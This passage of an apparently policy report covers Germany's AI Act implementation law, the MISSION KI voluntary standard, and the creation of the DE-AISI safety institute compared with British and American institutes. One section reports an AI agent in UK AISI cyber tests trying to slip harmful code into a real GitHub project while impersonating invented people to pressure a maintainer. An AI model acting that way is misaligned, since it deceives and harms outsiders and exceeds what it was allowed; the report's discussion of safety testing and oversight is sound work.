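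Of Germany's requests, the Omnibus most clearly met the one for a delay, although the late harmonised standards were an argument for delay regardless of Germany's request. The evidence on relief for industrial AI is more indirect. When the Bundestag's digital committee revised the German implementing law in June, it removed machinery from a reference to the Act's main list of product laws and cited the EU's Machinery Regulation separately (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). This would fit an EU-level change that spares machine builders from meeting two sets of rules, but the amendment contains no explanation.

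Other parts of the Act went ahead. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) notes that new transparency duties applied from 2 August 2026 and that the Commission and national authorities could now check compliance and punish violations. Bitkom complained that too many questions were still open.

### KI-MIG and the Federal Network Agency

Germany needed a national law to name those authorities. The law, known as KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it in committee, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained. Wildberger had promised a lean law without a new "super-authority" for AI, so KI-MIG builds on existing bodies.

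The main authority is the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which enforces the Act wherever KI-MIG doesn't name another authority, for instance for AI in education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers. It also receives complaints from the public and coordinates the other authorities. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, existing product authorities remain responsible for their products, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models. BNetzA describes itself as an "enabler", with a sandbox for small companies and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The tool should help companies that are unsure whether their product is low-risk enough for the MISSION KI standard.

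The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) has weaknesses. A special chamber at BNetzA supervises high-risk AI used by the police, border authorities and courts. Its three members are BNetzA's president and vice-presidents, although the law calls the chamber completely independent. If BNetzA suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it can use its powers only with the Finance Ministry's agreement, and if the two can't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* raises another concern, that the 16 states could each apply the rules differently. The government has to evaluate the whole structure within 18 months and again within three years.

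KI-MIG requires BNetzA's coordination centre to make it easier to set up voluntary codes under Article 95(2), which covers codes based on the EU's ethics guidelines. The MISSION KI standard would fit this task, which the law gives to an authority with permanent staff, but BNetzA's announcement of its new role doesn't mention the standard.

### Should duties wait for standards?

The case for fewer duties rests partly on cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by digital industry associations, cites Commission data to argue that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over 300,000 euros to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. A start-up, unlike a corporation, can't spread that cost over many products. However, the figure can hardly apply to low-risk AI.

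The better argument is that a technical standard has to exist before the legal duty that depends on it. The Parliament's draft would have required developers to ensure an appropriate level of predictability and interpretability throughout a model's life, and Andrulis told the Bundestag that nobody could foresee the cost of such duties. If experts haven't agreed on how to measure interpretability, a developer can't know whether its model is legal, and a cautious one may not release it. A standard turns the legal phrase into a test that an engineer can run. The argument has some support from Kilian (2026), who told the Bundestag that many European technology companies were still very unsure how to put the Act into practice.

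Supporters of binding duties want to protect people who never chose the product. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program can't choose a different one, and she may not know that the program exists. Competition for buyers won't fix this, because the employer who bought the program isn't the one harmed and may be happy with it.

*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) made a similar argument about the joint paper. Bareis argued that a flaw in a foundation model can spread into thousands of applications, and that the joint paper would have shifted the burden of dealing with it from developers to the small firms and public agencies that use their models. He also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. The joint paper did allow for checks and later sanctions, so he overstates the case, but its conditions for sanctions were so demanding that developers would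 have had little to fear for years.

Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) supports this with the history of medicines and aviation, where strict rules often went together with progress. In the Bundestag, the Greens Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026), in *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, call for the Act's swift application, strong consumer protection and independent supervisors, all of which they regard as conditions for economic success. Wildberger partly agrees, and told the Bundestag that safety was Germany's "moat".

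Both camps want standards but disagree about what should happen until they exist. Supporters of restraint would wait for them before imposing duties, because vague duties deter careful firms first. Their opponents reply that people go unprotected in the meantime, and that companies have little reason to agree on tests until a law is coming. The history of the harmonised standards supports the point about companies, since the committees began work on them because the Commission had requested them to support the Act. The camps also have different small firms in mind. Light rules for models help a developer like Aleph Alpha, but they can hurt a company that has to build a safe product on someone else's model.

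For supporters of restraint, the MISSION KI standard is close to the ideal. It costs little, firms can ignore it, and lawmakers could use it to learn what testing involves before making any of it compulsory. Their opponents can accept the standard for a product such as a photo sorter, whose buyer bears most of the harm if it fails. They find it harder to accept for the parking-permit chatbot, even though the law treats the chatbot as low-risk, because the city buys it but a resident pays the fine if it gives a wrong answer. They would want the city to require at least outside validation.

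The postponement has also left a gap in the rules for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, hiring software doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and the MISSION KI standard wasn't written for it. Until then, rejected applicants have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment.

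## The case for state testing of frontier models: AI safety institutes compared with MISSION KI

Hiring software and parking-permit chatbots can harm people through the tasks they are used for. A frontier model can also do harm through abilities that no customer asked for, such as finding security holes in other software. The AI Act already requires developers to test the most capable models, but supporters of state testing think a government also needs its own experts to examine them, ideally before release.

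Supporters of state testing give two reasons for not relying on product standards or company reports. An assessment under a standard like MISSION KI's starts from a use case and covers what could go wrong there. If a model can find flaws in operating systems, an attacker will use it for that, whatever use case a customer described. A company report covers the tests the company chose to run and publish, and the company can't know how well a German bank or power station is defended. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) adds a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market, while national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

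A model called Mythos made this argument a political issue in the spring of 2026. Its American developer, Anthropic, warned that the model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems, and delayed the release. The German government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Britain did have access, and CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a statement from a research centre for trusted AI, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release.

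In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the association Bitkom cites Mythos as evidence that Germany was poorly prepared and that the federal government lacked a detailed picture of what frontier models can do. Bitkom usually asks for fewer rules, which makes its call for a new state body somewhat more credible. But the body it wants would have no regulatory powers, so it would place little burden on Bitkom's members.

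### What the British institute does

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology ministry. The institute tests frontier models, researches how to make them safer and advises the government. It has 66 million pounds a year (about 76 million euros), priority access to state computing power and, by Bitkom's count, more than 250 staff. Bitkom describes it as a kind of technology start-up inside the government. Within eleven weeks it had hired leading researchers and experts from AI companies, with personal help from the then prime minister. It pays better than the rest of the civil service.

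To find out what a model could do for a determined attacker, testers at an AI safety institute often give it more freedom than a customer would. They may weaken its safeguards, give it software tools and let it use the internet. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that UK AISI ran extensive security tests on Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release.

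*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026. The most serious case involved a genuine open-source project on GitHub. An agent tried to get harmful code into the project's software, and posed as invented people who pressed one of the maintainers to accept the change. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access but had not actively monitored what it did. The institute's own team discovered the behaviour, published an account of it and set out to change how it tests.

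The incident supports the case for state testing, since checking a developer's paperwork would probably not have revealed that an agent might deceive a stranger to get its code accepted. It also shows that the tests can endanger people not involved in them. Wählisch concludes that a German institute needs strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents.

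UK AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, because it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, improve its safeguards or postpone a release. Bitkom believes that developers grant access voluntarily because they benefit from the institute's expertise. Wählisch is more sceptical. He argues that the institute may lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too sharply, and that a company can mention government testing in its own report without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded. Both accounts can be true, but Wählisch's gives outsiders a reason to be cautious when a company says the government has tested its model.

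### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and revised its mission to give more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Testing remains part of its work. In a June 2026 paper, Bitkom recommends that a German institute join the established evaluation work of the British and American institutes.

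Wählisch takes the episode as a warning that a new government can quickly change which risks an institute studies and how it deals with companies. He recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. These measures would offer some protection, but a government that funds an institute can still change its mission. Britain has also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

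American policy affects Germany more directly, because the models Germany most wants to test come from American companies. In June 2026 the US government decided to block access to Anthropic models that are good at detecting software vulnerabilities. Asked about this, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said in DPA's *Minister* (2026) that countries unable to help shape such technology could "very quickly find ourselves among the victims". A German institute would only partly solve this problem, because its experts couldn't test a model that Washington withheld.

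### Germany's route to DE-AISI

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany and the other participating governments committed to supporting the development of AI safety institutes and the networks between them. Their Statement of Intent, attached to the Seoul Declaration, describes the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance on AI systems that are available commercially or to the public.

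Germany took more than two years to act on this. Meanwhile, the information security office BSI led the government's work on AI security. Researchers from the AI research centre DFKI, the cybersecurity centre CISPA and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg wrote a detailed concept for a German institute. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, told CERTAIN that the institute shouldn't become yet another centre. He wanted "a roof with interfaces" to standardization, AI developers, German industry and the authorities.

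On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to set up the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. The next day Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was catching up with Britain, the United States and France.

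The institute officially started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) names the digital and interior ministries as its founders. It is virtual for now and draws on two existing authorities. BSI covers security, mainly protection against cyberattacks, while BNetzA covers safety, meaning whether a model could itself become dangerous, for instance because people lose control of it. The institute has begun exchanges with its French and British counterparts and with the EU's AI Office.

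Progress since then has been slow. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised a government answer to parliament, which said that there were no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and that it would grow step by step. The commitment in "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030" to expand the institute followed about a week later.

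### What the government has left open

The government hasn't settled how broad the institute's work should be. According to Pralle and colleagues, the council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The institute is also meant to evaluate the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security-relevant findings on to companies and civil society.

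Bitkom wants DE-AISI to cover only offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Researchers at DFKI want the institute to look also at privacy, ethics and human oversight, and at AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. This would bring DE-AISI much closer to MISSION KI's subjects, but it would also overlap with the work of BNetzA and the data protection authorities, and could easily give a small new institute more work than it could do well. Bitkom's list is the better place to start, because other German bodies already work on fairness and data protection, while few can test whether a model helps someone design a pathogen.

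Even an institute with a narrow remit must decide which models to cover. Pralle and colleagues would include general-purpose models and some specialised systems, such as genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and might help someone create a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that too wide a definition of "frontier" would overextend the institute.

Legal form matters mainly because of pay. A federal rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023, according to figures from the payroll platform Rise cited by Pralle and colleagues. Like Bitkom, they see advantages in a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds risky innovation projects. A 2023 law lets SPRIND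 decide for itself to pay above the limit if it has compelling reasons, and lets it carry part of its money over into later years. DE-AISI would need a similar law, because becoming a GmbH would not by itself bring these freedoms.

The budget proposals mostly follow the British example. Pralle and colleagues report figures from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year. The higher figure comes from Bitkom, which asks for at least 100 million euros over the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. Bitkom would release the money in stages, as the institute recruits leading experts. This condition is sensible for an institute that so far relies on two authorities for its capacity, because money alone won't give it the reputation that attracts such experts.

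The institute's permanent seat is also undecided. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries. Saarbrücken, Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Bonn also had supporters, and Saarland offered to pay the institute's rent for a time. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, because the institute will often have to advise ministries at short notice and may handle classified material.

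### Confidential access and the regulators

The present set-up may discourage developers from working with DE-AISI. Suppose an American company lets it test an unreleased model, and the testers find a serious flaw. BNetzA doesn't supervise general-purpose models, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers over them where this is necessary for BNetzA's own market surveillance. BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues argue that a company which foresees this might refuse to share the confidential information that the institute's work depends on.

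The government answers that DE-AISI is not a regulator. BSI has said that the institute will carry out no regulatory or market surveillance activities, and invest-in.berlin repeats the official description of it as a "think and do tank". Pralle and colleagues find this promising but would go further, suggesting that DE-AISI could share only general findings about frontier AI with BSI and BNetzA and keep information about individual developers to itself.

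That would be hard to arrange at the moment, because the two authorities supply the institute's capacity. A non-regulatory mandate limits what DE-AISI may do, but developers will also want to know how BNetzA may use what its own staff have learned. A separate company with its own employees could promise confidentiality more convincingly, which is a reason besides pay to choose a GmbH.

Wählisch, by contrast, worries that DE-AISI could produce impressive research that changes nothing if there is no formal process for passing its evaluations to an authority that can act. He wants the government to specify when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved and when the public should be told about a risk. Stricter confidentiality makes this harder. The government could ease the conflict by publishing a short list of findings that the institute must always report, so that developers would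 know the terms before sharing a model.

### Why MISSION KI was not a German safety institute

MISSION KI and the three institutes all had something to do with testing AI, but they differ in almost every other respect:

| | MISSION KI | UK AISI | CAISI | DE-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Ordinary AI applications below the high-risk threshold | Frontier models, some before release | Advanced AI models | Frontier models, with a focus on cyber risks and loss of control |
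| Who tests | The company itself, with optional outside validation | Government experts | Government experts | Experts from BSI and BNetzA |
| Legal powers | None | None over developers; access is voluntary | Founded as a testing and standards body, not a regulator | None of its own |
| Funding | About 32 million euros in total, for three pillars | 66 million pounds a year | US federal budget | No long-term budget yet; proposals of 60 to 75 million euros a year or more |
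| Status | Ended in December 2025 | Running since 2023 | Renamed and given a new mission in 2025 | First phase since August 2026 |
| Main output | A voluntary quality standard and a test portal | Model evaluations, research and advice to government | Evaluations and standards work | Assessments for the federal government; work towards international standards |

The funding figures are not directly comparable. MISSION KI's money covered 32 months and also paid for data spaces and start-up support, so only part of it went into testing. Even the full sum averages only about 12 million euros a year, less than a sixth of UK AISI's budget.

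A start-up might build the parking-permit chatbot from the MISSION KI example on a frontier model. The start-up's own assessment would cover whether residents get correct answers, while a safety institute would test whether the underlying model could, for example, help a criminal break into the city's computer network. The chatbot could work very well and receive a perfect MISSION KI report even if the underlying model were a serious security risk.

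Self-assessment suits the first kind of test much better than the second. A start-up can judge answers about parking permits, but it lacks the expertise and computing power to look for dangerous abilities in someone else's model. The developer has both, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Testing must also continue indefinitely, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. MISSION KI had a fixed end date, so it couldn't have done this. It was already running when the promise was made in Seoul, but it didn't fulfil that promise. Pralle and colleagues write that the council's decision of June 2026 did.

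The two kinds of testing overlap somewhat in methods and standards. Both have to establish how a system behaves under attack. BSI, whose cloud criteria went into the MISSION KI standard, now supplies part of DE-AISI's capacity. DFKI, which worked with MISSION KI's Kaiserslautern centre, employs three of the researchers behind the concept for a German institute. Bitkom wants DE-AISI to contribute to shared safety benchmarks and international standards, including ISO standards. Methods that DE-AISI's experts develop for frontier models could later reach ordinary products through these benchmarks and standards.

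It is less clear whether MISSION KI handed anything over to DE-AISI. Neither Pralle and colleagues nor invest-in.berlin mentions the project when describing the institute's origins, and both name BSI and BNetzA as its foundation. The digital ministry could easily have organised a transfer of staff, tools or results, since it was responsible for MISSION KI in its last months and then helped to found DE-AISI. But the institute started eight months after the project ended, so the people who had worked on the standard had plenty of time to take other jobs.
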